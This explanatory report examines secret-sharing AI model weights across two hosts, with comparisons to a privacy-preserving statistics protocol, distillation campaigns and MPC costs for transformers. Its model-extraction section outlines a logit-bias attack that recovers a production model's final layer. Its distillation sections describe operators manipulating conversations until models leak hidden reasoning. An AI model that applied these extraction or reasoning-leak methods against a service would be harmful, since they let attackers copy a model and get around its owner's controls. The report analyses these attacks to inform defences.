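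### Refreshing and erasing eight terabytes

A share can be any number up to the modulus, however small the weight it hides. Developers often store a weight in one or two bytes, but each share of it might take eight. At that size, each host needs 8 terabytes to store its shares of a trillion-parameter model.

If host A sent host B a separate random number for every weight once a week, the traffic would average about 13 megabytes per second, which is easy to manage between data centres. The hosts could avoid this traffic by using the seed shortcut from the COVID-19 system to generate the same trillion numbers from 32 shared bytes. Each host would then only have to read its 8 terabytes, add the numbers and write the results back. At 10 gigabytes per second in each direction, this would take less than half an hour.

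The shortcut works badly for the original split, though. An owner could save bandwidth by sending one host a seed instead of its full set of shares. But if the host kept the seed, a thief could take the host's entire half of the model by copying 32 bytes, and limits on outgoing data would not prevent it. The host should expand the seed into shares on arrival and then erase the seed.

A busy service runs many copies of a model. With 50 copies on each side, each host would have to rewrite 400 terabytes. Both sides of a copy must switch together, because A's new shares produce nonsense when combined with B's old ones. The hosts could do this by taking one pair of copies out of service at a time. If the owner had split the weights separately for each pair, a thief would also need both shares to come from the same pair.

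Making sure the old shares are gone is harder than making new ones. Storage systems keep automatic snapshots, and solid-state drives can retain data after a program has overwritten it. A failed drive may go back to its manufacturer with the shares still on it. The owner can always supply new shares, so the hosts can switch off backups, which removes one common source of stray copies.

A host can also encrypt each week's stored shares under a new key and destroy the key at the end of the week. It then has to erase 32 bytes reliably instead of 8 terabytes. But the running model still needs its shares unencrypted in memory, so this doesn't protect against an intruder who copied them from there.

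Neither method lets a host prove that it has erased every copy of its old shares. The host can show that it holds the new shares by answering queries with them, but no test can rule out an old copy elsewhere. An auditor can inspect the host's equipment and procedures, which gives useful evidence but falls well short of proof.

Refresh loses most of its benefit if even one host keeps its old shares. Suppose host A always erases its old shares and host B never does. A thief who copies A's shares in March can break into B in October and find B's March shares still on a disk. A thief who starts with B in March and breaks into A in October fails, because A has erased its March shares by then. About half of double thefts would happen in the first order, so refresh would reduce the risk from separate thefts from 2% to about 1%, instead of to 0.015%.

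### Split signing keys

Organisations already split digital signing keys, which are secrets that have to last for years. A signing key is a number that lets its holder approve messages, such as payments or website certificates, in a way that anyone can check. In a threshold system, several parties hold shares of the key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce a signature, which they do without ever putting the key together. *Proactive public key and signature systems*, by Herzberg, Jakobsson and colleagues, applied share refresh to such keys in 1997. The key stays the same for as long as its users need it, but an attacker has to break into several places within a short time.

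The public randomness service drand uses a key of this kind. Independent organisations hold the shares and jointly sign a new message every few seconds, and each signature provides an unpredictable number that anyone can verify. When members join or leave, the existing holders deal new shares to the new group, and the public key stays the same. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for clients also split the keys that authorise payments, and some of the protocols for this refresh the shares regularly.

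These systems are a closer precedent than DAP for keeping the shares of one secret apart for years. They also involve the same awkward steps, such as coordinating a refresh between separate organisations and trusting each to erase its old share. But a typical key is 32 bytes, so the trillion-parameter model's shares are 250 billion times larger. A small tamper-resistant device can hold a key share and never release it. Refreshing the share takes a moment, and an operator can keep track of every copy.

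The operators can also replace the key. If a custody company suspects that someone has stolen enough shares, it can move the money to a new key, so that the stolen shares no longer control it. Changing drand's key is possible but would be more disruptive, because every program that checks its signatures would need the new public key. The owner of a stolen model can't do anything equivalent.

### Recorded traffic

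An attacker with enough computing power could break the encryption that protects the shares on their way to the servers, but not the secret sharing itself. An attacker can record the encrypted shares now and wait for a way to decrypt them.

DAP relies by default on X25519, a method for a sender and a recipient to agree on a secret key. Geoghegan and colleagues require every implementation to support it unless a deployment's rules specify something else. A large enough quantum computer could break X25519.

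The Leader is in the best position to exploit a break in the encryption, because the Helper's encrypted shares pass through it. A Leader that kept those shares and later found a way to decrypt them would have both shares of every report, without the Helper's cooperation. The HTTPS connection that carries the report doesn't prevent this, because it ends at the Leader. Someone who recorded the traffic outside the Leader would have to break the HTTPS encryption first and then the encryption on both shares.

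Someone who stole the Helper's private key could decrypt every recorded share that a device had encrypted with the matching public key, without having to break the encryption method. The draft suggests that devices store an Aggregator's public key for a period on the order of days, and that the Aggregator accept reports under an old key for at least twice as long. It sets no maximum lifetime for keys. A Helper that changed its key every few weeks and destroyed the old ones would limit how much one theft could reveal.

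The encryption on a report therefore has to hold for as long as the answer could be used to hurt someone, even if the servers keep its shares for only a day. That period is very short for a page-loading time, but a report that shows a human rights worker using a particular app could still be dangerous ten years later.

With weights, by contrast, someone who recorded both deliveries from the owner to the hosts and later decrypted them would have the complete model. Refreshing the shares would not prevent this, because the recorded shares match each other. A thief could also use recorded refresh messages. In the example above, a thief with the mismatched shares 50 and 28 needs only the 31 that host A sent over the network. Herzberg and colleagues prove that their basic refresh is unconditionally secret if the messages travel in perfect secrecy. If the servers have to encrypt the messages, the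 protection is only as strong as the encryption.

A break in the encryption ten years from now would probably harm people whose data is in old reports more than the owner of an old model, which would be obsolete by then. A break within a few months would be much worse for the owner. But the owner could respond more easily, because changing the encryption between an owner and two hosts involves three organisations, whereas a statistics system also has to update millions of phones or browsers. The owner could also avoid the network for the first delivery by sending the shares on physical drives.

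An earlier break became a more pressing possibility on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the statement does not show whether X25519 is affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards institute, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

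Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) had backed the US government's call for everyone to make that move sooner. The eight companies that signed it include Apple and Google, which built the COVID-19 system, and Cloudflare, which employs two of DAP's authors.

DAP's design makes the change fairly simple. An Aggregator can offer several encryption methods at once, in order of preference, and each device uses one that it supports. The Helper's half is more urgent to upgrade, because an attacker needs both halves and the Leader already has its own. An Aggregator that stopped offering X25519 would lose reports from devices without the new software. Reports that devices have already sent stay under the old encryption, and a Leader that recorded them can keep trying to break it.

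## What the outputs reveal

Secure multi-party computation hides everything except the result, which gets no protection. Two colleagues could use MPC to find their average salary without either disclosing a figure, but if the average is $60,000, the one who earns $50,000 knows at once that the other earns $70,000. The protocol did its job. The two of them simply chose to compute something that gives the secret away. (Flawed protocols and cheating participants can leak more than the result, which is a separate problem.)

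A statistics service can choose to release results that reveal little about any one person. A model's owner has much less choice, because customers pay for the model's answers and every answer depends on the weights.

### Batches and the subtraction attack

Suppose a health authority asks how many phones showed an exposure warning and gets 240 out of 1,000. One more report then arrives, from Alice's phone, and the authority collects the batch again and gets 241 out of 1,001. Neither total alone reveals her answer, but subtracting one from the other reveals that her phone showed a warning. Geoghegan and colleagues designed DAP to prevent this subtraction attack by letting the Collector have each batch only once. After that, the Aggregators refuse any late report that would have belonged to the batch.

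Repeating a report can similarly reveal what it contains. A malicious Leader that could put 500 copies of Alice's report in a batch with 100 others would get a total of at least 500 if her phone showed a warning and at most 100 if it didn't. An honest Helper prevents this by rejecting repeated identifiers.

The minimum batch size is meant to prevent the release of a "total" that covers only one or two people. The draft doesn't specify a number, because a safe minimum depends on what the devices measure and whether the deployment adds noise. It advises Aggregators to refuse a task whose minimum is too small. The devices also bind the task's settings to their encrypted reports, which prevents a Leader from lowering the minimum without the Helper detecting the change.

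Even with these rules, a total can reveal individual answers. If all 1,000 phones in a batch showed a warning, the total of 1,000 shows that they all did. An attacker can also fill a batch with 999 reports from fake devices and subtract their known answers from the total to find the one real answer. In one of DAP's modes, the Leader chooses which reports form a batch, so it could pick only those from a single person. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest checking that devices are genuine, or hiding which device sent which report. Neither helps against someone who already knows the other 999 answers, so the servers need to add noise to protect against that.

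### Differential privacy

*DisAgg* (2026), a paper on adding up contributions from many devices, gives the standard definition of differential privacy. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a result, and let D and D′ be "neighbouring" datasets, which differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

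When δ = 0, adding, removing or changing one record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A positive δ allows a small probability of exceeding that limit. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy.

The usual method for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls equally on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the noise's density at x is ½e^(−|x|).

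In the worst case, an attacker knows that 239 of the other phones showed a warning and wants to know whether Alice's did too. The published figure is 241.3. If her phone showed a warning, the true total is 240 and the noise was 1.3, which has density ½e^(−1.3) = 0.136. If it didn't, the total is 239 and the noise was 2.3, with density 0.050. The published figure is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as likely if her phone showed a warning. An attacker who started with even odds should now put the chance of a warning at 73%, and no published figure could push it higher. At ε = 8, the same attacker could reach 99.97%.

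The health authority loses very little accuracy. At ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time, whether the batch holds a thousand phones or ten million.

Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. If the Collector could fetch the same batch 100 times, each with fresh noise, the average would usually be within 0.3 of the true count, close enough to tell 239 from 240. The collect-once rule is therefore still needed even with noise. The draft lets a deployment relax its batch rules if it has other protection such as differential privacy, but each party should have to opt in explicitly so that nobody does it by mistake.

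### Where deployments add the noise

DAP treats differential privacy as optional. Geoghegan and Jones present it as a separate layer that limits what others can infer from the outputs, while MPC protects the inputs.

Noise can be added at several places, and the choice greatly affects accuracy. If 10,000 phones each randomise a yes-or-no answer at ε = 1 before sending it, the errors add up and the estimated total is typically off by about 96. If a trusted server added noise once, to the total, the result would typically be off by about 1.4. DAP has no server that sees the total, so the draft suggests that each Aggregator add its own noise to its subtotal. A dishonest Aggregator can subtract its own noise but not the other's, which still protects people. Using two sets of noise raises the typical error from 1.4 to 2. *DisAgg* describes another option, in which every device adds a tiny amount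 of noise and only the sum has enough to protect people.

In the COVID-19 system, the phones added the noise, at ε = 8. Geoghegan recounts that testers had to use special builds with the noise turned off to get predictable results. At ε = 8, about 335 phones in a million would turn a given 0 into a 1. Analysts can subtract 335, but the actual number varies by about 18 in either direction, which is enough to hide any single phone. But in a batch of 1,000 phones, there would usually be no flips.

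Published settings for other two-server deployments are scarce. Mozilla says the aggregation service in its advertising measurement adds noise to the summaries advertisers receive. Geoghegan and Jones give no ε for Divvi Up's tasks.

Google has built a system that makes the privacy setting checkable, though it relies on secure hardware instead of two servers. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how each device checks that a policy is in a public log, then attaches it to its data. The policy fixes ε, δ and the noise algorithm, and the hardware releases only results that comply with it. The guarantee applies per upload rather than per person, so the limit for somebody who uploads ten times can be up to ten times weaker.

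### Every answer is a sample of the model

Suppose a model has three secret weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ from three inputs. A customer who enters 1, 0, 0 gets w₁ as the answer. Two more queries give w₂ and w₃, so the customer learns the whole model even if the two hosts keep their shares secret. Recovering a model, or a close imitation of it, from its answers is called model extraction.

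Language models are much harder to reconstruct, partly because text conveys so little information. A model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can convey at most log₂ 200,000, or 17.6 bits, per token. A trillion eight-bit weights contain 8 trillion bits. Unless the weights are highly compressible, a thief would need at least 450 billion tokens to reconstruct them, and far more in practice, since most words in a sentence are predictable. No known method comes close to this limit.

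A service leaks information faster if it returns more than text. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The final layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden size. For example, a toy model might have four tokens and a hidden size of 2, with a final layer that turns the hidden numbers (a, b) into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three prompts produce the following scores.

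| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2, −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

A customer who sees only the scores can notice that row C is row B minus row A. No matter how many prompts the customer tries, every new row is a combination of A and B. The number of independent rows in a table is its rank, and here the rank can't exceed the hidden size, so the customer learns that the hidden size is 2. The customer can also work out the final layer from rows A and B, except for which coordinates the model uses for its hidden numbers.

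In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the outputs of commercial models to recover some of their weights. The interfaces returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers used the bonus to push different tokens to the top, then corrected for it, which gave them the scores of all tokens a few at a time. For under $20, they recovered the final layers of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage and confirmed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

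The method recovers only the last layer. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a hidden size of 10,000, that layer has two billion numbers, or 0.2% of a trillion-parameter model. The method is still a useful warning for anyone designing a split service. The simplest protocol would send the user both shares of every score and let the user's device pick the token, so the user would get all the scores without any trickery. To withhold the scores, the hosts have to pick the token while the scores are still in shares, which takes extra computation.

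### Copying the behaviour instead

A rival rarely needs a strong model's exact weights, because it can collect the model's answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling somebody else's model without permission is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked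 it to grade answers against a checklist.

The accusations grew over the year. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, according to a news report carried by the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July. The periods overlap, so the totals may include some of the same exchanges. Anthropic's threat report from that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentions one distillation case involving its most capable class of models.

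OpenAI made a similar accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), which describes operators who wanted the model's hidden reasoning, the working notes it produces before a final answer. They manipulated conversations until the model repeated its notes, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database, so splitting the weights between two hosts would have made no difference. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI named Moonshot. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered allegations that both companies had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

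In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of distillation, the four above plus StepFun and Z.AI, and describe it as the core of the companies' AI development. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

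The developers have stronger evidence of who sent the traffic than of what it achieved. Anthropic matched network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations from other companies, but outsiders can't examine those records, and the accusers compete with the accused. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a response that calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and objects to treating it as theft or a security threat. China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). A search in late 2026 found no detailed rebuttal from the accused companies.

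### What an imitation is worth

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. That can be plenty for training another model. Epoch AI put the dataset of worked examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model at 6.4 billion tokens. But even 400 billion tokens is below the theoretical minimum of 450 billion for recovering a trillion eight-bit weights exactly.

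Nobody outside the companies can measure how much they gained from distillation. A clean test would train the same model with and without the copied answers, but CNAS points out that analysts have neither the starting model nor the data. Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which fits distillation and a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills equally well. Epoch AI found real improvements on particular tests in its limited measurements of openly available distilled models. CNAS also argues that competitive firms wouldn't spend so much on distillation if it didn't work, which is a reasonable inference but doesn't show how large the gain is.

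Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has all of its abilities, including those nobody thought to test, and pays only to run it. Someone who distills the model, by training an imitation on its answers, must already have a decent model and enough computing power to train it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that the result depends partly on that computing power and on how many answers the distiller collects. The imitation learns mainly the skills that the distiller asked about. It may also lack the original's safeguards, so it can pose a similar risk of misuse to a stolen model.

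A competitor can benefit from a strong model without copying its answers. It can have the model clean a dataset, invent practice problems, or grade a weaker model's attempts. Shortening the answers doesn't remove their value, because a grade is only a few bits, but grading a difficult programming task correctly can take a very capable model.

Distillation makes secret sharing less valuable to a model's owner, but not pointless. Distillation can take many months of queries, costs money and leaves a record of the accounts used, whereas someone who steals the weights gets a perfect copy and may leave no trace. But an owner who splits the weights between two hosts and then sells unrestricted access has guarded only against theft of the weights, not against distillation.

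### Could noise protect the weights?

Differential privacy adds noise so that a health authority can publish useful counts while hiding each person. The noise makes "neighbouring" datasets hard to tell apart, meaning datasets that differ in one person's record, because the system protects individual people. Trying to hide a model in the same way is difficult because the owner has to decide which two models should be hard to tell apart.

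If two models count as neighbours when they differ in a single weight, a service could probably meet the privacy definition with little noise, but the guarantee would be worthless. It would protect one weight from a thief who may know all the others, and such a thief already has the model. A thief could also tolerate small errors in every weight, since developers round weights to a byte or less to save memory and the models still work.

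The opposite choice is to make any two models neighbours, so that the answers reveal almost nothing about which model is running, but this makes the service useless. Suppose an untrained model answers a certain question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. At ε = 1, a good model can then be right at most 2.7 times in 1,000. For it to be right 90% of the time, e^ε must be at least 900, so ε must be about 6.8 for that one question. Over a hundred such questions, the total ε is 680, which is too large to limit what the answers reveal.

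An intermediate definition could treat models as neighbours if they behave almost identically. This would stop a thief from learning which of two such models the hosts run, but either model would meet the thief's needs.

The failure comes from a difference between the two secrets. A count gives useful information about a group, and removing any one person changes it little. A model's answers are useful because of its weights, which are the entire secret. Developers can apply differential privacy during training, defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one person's data. This protects the people in the training data but leaves the finished model as easy to imitate as before.

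Noise also harms ordinary customers more than distillers. If the owner makes 10% of yes-or-no answers wrong at random, a customer who asks once has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. A distiller who asks five times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The owner could give the same wrong answer whenever a question is repeated, but the distiller could reword the question. DAP's collect-once rule keeps attackers from averaging noise away, but a model service can't limit everyone to one question.

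### Partial defences

Owners can still make extraction slower and more expensive. Withholding token probabilities largely blocks the attack on the final layer, but someone distilling the model can learn from its text alone.

Hiding a model's reasoning does more to prevent distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes several overlapping defences of this kind. Citing its figures, O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that saw the exact reasoning outperformed those that saw only summaries. The company now scans the instructions its models send to outside software for leaked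 reasoning. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface drops the reasoning that followed it. O’Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Many honest customers use a model more than that, so a rate limit low enough to curb this traffic would also restrict them. A limit would have affected the later traffic more, since it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. But operators can get around a limit by opening more accounts.

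Account checks make extra accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened its checks for students, start-ups and security researchers, whose programmes the operators had exploited most often. Banning accounts achieved little on its own because, according to Just Security, new ones replaced them within hours. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those from unrelated customers.

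The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies report that distillers test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such measures.

All of these defences work better when the model's owner can see more traffic. When customers reach a model through a cloud company, the owner may see very little. Amazon's cloud business, for example, promises not to share prompts or answers with the companies that made the models. CNAS considers this a serious gap, because a distiller can spread its queries over several platforms so that each sees only a fraction of them.

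### Hidden prompts and abuse monitoring

The hosts can't filter answers for leaked reasoning when the user splits the prompt between them, as in the full arrangement. They see only random-looking numbers, and they can't read the answer because only the user combines its shares. Splitting only the weights doesn't cause this problem, since the user can send both hosts a readable prompt, which they can run through the secret-shared model and inspect as any host would.

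If prompts are hidden, nobody can see that they resemble each other, which is the most important evidence for catching distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

CNAS sorts the evidence into prompts, identities, network origins and behaviour over time, and hiding prompts would completely remove only the first. The hosts would still know who pays, where requests come from, and roughly how long each one is. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their activity, which hosts could detect without reading any content. Such signs are less useful against a careful operator. According to the WDEZ report, Anthropic also accused Moonshot and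 DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations through Claude and training on the replies. The volume and timing of those requests would look much like normal traffic from any busy chat service.

The designers could build inspection into the protocol by having the hosts run a small classifier on the shares of each prompt and reveal only whether it raised an alarm. This would add computation to every query. It would also tell the hosts something about the user, so the classifier's accuracy and what it looks for would affect the user's privacy. If the user learned the result, a distiller could keep rewording a prompt until it passed. Even a perfect check of individual prompts would miss a campaign in which each prompt looked harmless.

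To find a distillation campaign, the hosts would have to compare prompts from many accounts without reading them. Poplar finds strings that many users have in common while hiding the rare ones, so a similar protocol might reveal that thousands of accounts begin their prompts with the same paragraph. But Poplar needs exact matches, and distillers vary their wording. Two hosts could compare the meaning of prompts by working on shares of them, but this would take much more computation. They would also have to keep the shares of old prompts long enough to find the pattern, which gives up the quick deletion that makes statistics systems safe.

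Google's secure-hardware system uses a language model to sort private conversations into categories inside the hardware, then releases only noisy totals. An owner with totals like these could notice a sudden rise in, say, grading tasks. Differential privacy hides individuals but not large groups, so a campaign of 25,000 accounts would stand out clearly. But it would also keep the owner from learning which accounts were involved. Closing those accounts would require a way to identify them, and honest users would have to trust that this method worked only on distillers.

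## Adding up reports and running a transformer on shares

A statistics service does little except add numbers, and two servers can add shares without exchanging messages. A language model multiplies billions of numbers for every token it produces, with comparisons and divisions in between, and the servers must exchange messages to do these steps on shares. This accounts for most of the difference in the computing resources the two systems need.

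### Totals from three browsers

Suppose three browsers report which of four page layouts their users chose. The first and third users chose layout 3, and the second chose layout 1. Each browser writes its answer as a list with a single 1, then splits every entry modulo 97.

| | Leader's shares | Helper's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Browser 1: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 12, 88, 45, 7 | 85, 9, 53, 90 |
| Browser 2: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 60, 31, 74, 22 | 38, 66, 23, 75 |
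| Browser 3: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 5, 50, 90, 81 | 92, 47, 8, 16 |
| Subtotals | 77, 72, 15, 13 | 21, 25, 84, 84 |

The Collector adds the two rows of subtotals and gets 98, 97, 99 and 97, which are 1, 0, 2 and 0 modulo 97. One user chose layout 1 and two chose layout 3.

Each server did eight additions and sent the Collector four numbers. With a million browsers, it would do about four million additions, a trivial amount of work, and still send four numbers. The servers don't exchange any messages to compute the sum. The Leader needs to contact the Helper only to forward its half of each report and to check the report's proof of validity in a short exchange. This work isn't urgent, so a report that arrives at noon can wait until midnight.

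Geoghegan and Jones estimate that running a Helper on Amazon's cloud costs about $2,000 a month at 100 million reports a week, or roughly $5 per million reports. The database and its storage account for about 65% of this, computing for 25%, and data transfer and monitoring for 10%. The cryptography therefore costs little more than $1 per million reports, and storing records costs more than twice as much. The estimate excludes the Leader, which also receives the uploads and coordinates the work, so doubling the figure may underestimate the cost of the pair.

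### A transformer layer

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, it multiplies every list by weight matrices to produce three new lists, called the query, key and value. It multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant each token is to the others. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the layer mixes the values in those proportions. The result then goes through more weight matrices, with an activation function between them that treats large and small numbers differently. Normalisation steps keep the numbers within a workable range.

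On shares, some of these steps are nearly free and others are expensive, and it makes a difference whether the servers know the weights.

| Step | Servers know the weights | Weights are in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a weight matrix | No messages | One exchange |
| Queries × keys, proportions × values | One exchange each | One exchange each |
| Softmax, activation, normalisation | Many exchanges | Many exchanges |
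| Adding a layer's input to its output | No messages | No messages |

If the weights are public, each server multiplies its own share of the input by the weights. For example, if the weight is 12, an input of 5 can be split into the shares 80 and 22, which add up to 5 modulo 97. The first server computes 12 × 80, which is 87 modulo 97, and the second computes 12 × 22, which is 70. These results add up to 60 modulo 97, the correct product, and neither server has learned the input.

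### Multiplying by a weight that neither host has

This doesn't work if the weight is in shares as well, because parts of the product need one number from each host.

The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. A multiplication triple consists of two random numbers, A and B, and their product C = AB, all split into shares. In a real model, W is a matrix of weights, X is a list or matrix of inputs, and the triple consists of matrices of matching sizes, but single numbers are enough to show the steps.

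| | Value | Host 1's share | Host 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, the weight | 12 | 50 | 59 |
| X, the input | 5 | 80 | 22 |
| A, random | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| B, random | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| C = AB | 64 | 41 | 23 |

1. Each host subtracts its share of A from its share of W. The hosts exchange the results, 40 and 29, and add them to get E = W − A = 69.
2. They do the same with X and B, exchanging 66 and 15 to get F = X − B = 81.
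3. Since W = A + E and X = B + F, the product is WX = C + EB + AF + EF. Each host works out its part from its own shares and the two numbers they both know. Only host 1 adds EF, so that it counts once.

Host 1 computes 41 + 69 × 14 + 10 × 81 + 69 × 81, which is 34 modulo 97. Host 2 computes 23 + 69 × 7 + 30 × 81, which is 26 modulo 97. Their results add up to 60, which is 12 × 5. Both hosts have seen E, but it doesn't help them find the weight, because each possible value of A would give a different weight.

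E is as large as the weight matrix, but the weights don't change between queries, so the hosts can open E once, when they load the model, and keep the same A from then on. Each query then needs only a fresh B and the matching C, and the hosts exchange only F, which is the size of the input. At eight bytes per share, for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, F takes 80 kilobytes per token, while E takes 800 megabytes. Exchanging E for every query would require 8 terabytes of traffic in each direction for a trillion-parameter model.

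With E fixed, the hosts can also do part of the work early. The formula regroups as

WX = (C + EB) + (A + E)F = WB + WF.

The hosts can prepare their shares of WB in advance. When the query arrives, each host multiplies its share of W by F, which both hosts know, and adds its prepared share of WB. Secret weights therefore require one small exchange and one matrix multiplication per host at query time, the same number of multiplications as public weights.

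The hosts have to use a new B for each input. If they hid two inputs with the same B, subtracting one value of F from the other would give the difference between the inputs. The fixed A has to stay secret for as long as the weights do, because anyone who has both E and A can add them to get W. A weekly share refresh therefore has to replace the shares of A too.

### Who prepares the random numbers

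Making triples and similar material before a query is called preprocessing. The simplest way to do it is to have a trusted party, called a dealer, make the material and send each host its part. The dealer knows A, so it could compute the weights if either host gave it E. The owner already has the weights, so it is the obvious choice of dealer. But if users also want to hide their prompts from the owner, it is a poor choice, because as dealer it would know B and could recover the inputs with one host's help.

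*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports the resources such preprocessing needs for two of Meta's Llama 2 models. Each figure below is for one run of the model on a 128-token input, which is enough to produce one new token.

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dealer's material | 255 GB | 419 GB |
| Time to make it | 20 s | 41 s |
| Time to send it at 9.4 gigabits per second | 217 s | 357 s |
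| Time to run the model with it | 23 s | 38 s |

The 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the material for one token is about 16 times as large as the model. Sending that material would take about three hours at 305 megabits per second, the speed of the slower connection the researchers tested.

These figures are a problem for an owner who wants to act as the dealer. Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues report that an ordinary, unprotected run of the 7-billion-parameter model takes 0.37 seconds. The owner's trusted machine would spend over 50 times that long preparing the random material, and could have answered the query directly instead. The dealer's machine can at least prepare the material before queries arrive, and it is easier to protect because it needs no contact with users. But an owner who rents hosts because it is short of trusted hardware would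 be worse off.

Two hosts can also generate the material together, which removes the need to find a trusted dealer but adds computation and messages.

Only part of the material is there to hide the weights. Ma and colleagues ran SIGMA on a 7-billion-parameter model with inputs of 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and needed 72, 96 and 146 gigabytes of material. Each extra token adds about 1.5 gigabytes, which leaves roughly 48 gigabytes that don't depend on input length. That is about seven bytes per parameter, close to what one host would need for its share of a random mask for every weight. Opening E once and keeping A would probably avoid resending most of those 48 gigabytes, but at 128 tokens this would save only about a fifth of the total. Most of the rest is for the steps between the matrix multiplications.

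### Why softmax and activations are expensive

An ordinary computer can check directly whether a number is negative, but two hosts that each hold a share of the number can't. In arithmetic modulo 97, let the numbers from 49 to 96 stand for negative values, so that 92 means −5. The shares 80 and 22 give 5, while 80 and 12 give −5. The first host has 80 in both cases, so it can't tell the sign from its own share. To find the sign, the hosts have to work out together whether their shares wrap around past 97, without revealing the shares or, in most cases, the answer.

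Activation functions need this kind of test for every number they process. Softmax needs many more, because it usually starts by finding the largest score. It then subtracts that score from all of them, takes exponentials and divides each by their total. Normalisation divides by a square root. Exponentials, divisions and square roots each need their own small protocol when computed on shares.

SIGMA handles them with function secret sharing, in which the dealer splits a function instead of a number. In a toy version, the dealer lists the activation function's value for all 97 possible inputs in a table, picks a random shift, say 30, and moves every entry down 30 rows, wrapping the last rows round to the top. It then gives each host a share of every entry and a share of the shift. To apply the function to a secret 60, the hosts add their shares of the shift to their shares of the input and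 reveal the sum, 90. Neither host knows the shift, so the sum doesn't reveal the input. Each host then reads row 90 of its own table, and the two entries are shares of the function's value at 60. The hosts must then discard the table, because reusing it would reveal the difference between the two inputs.

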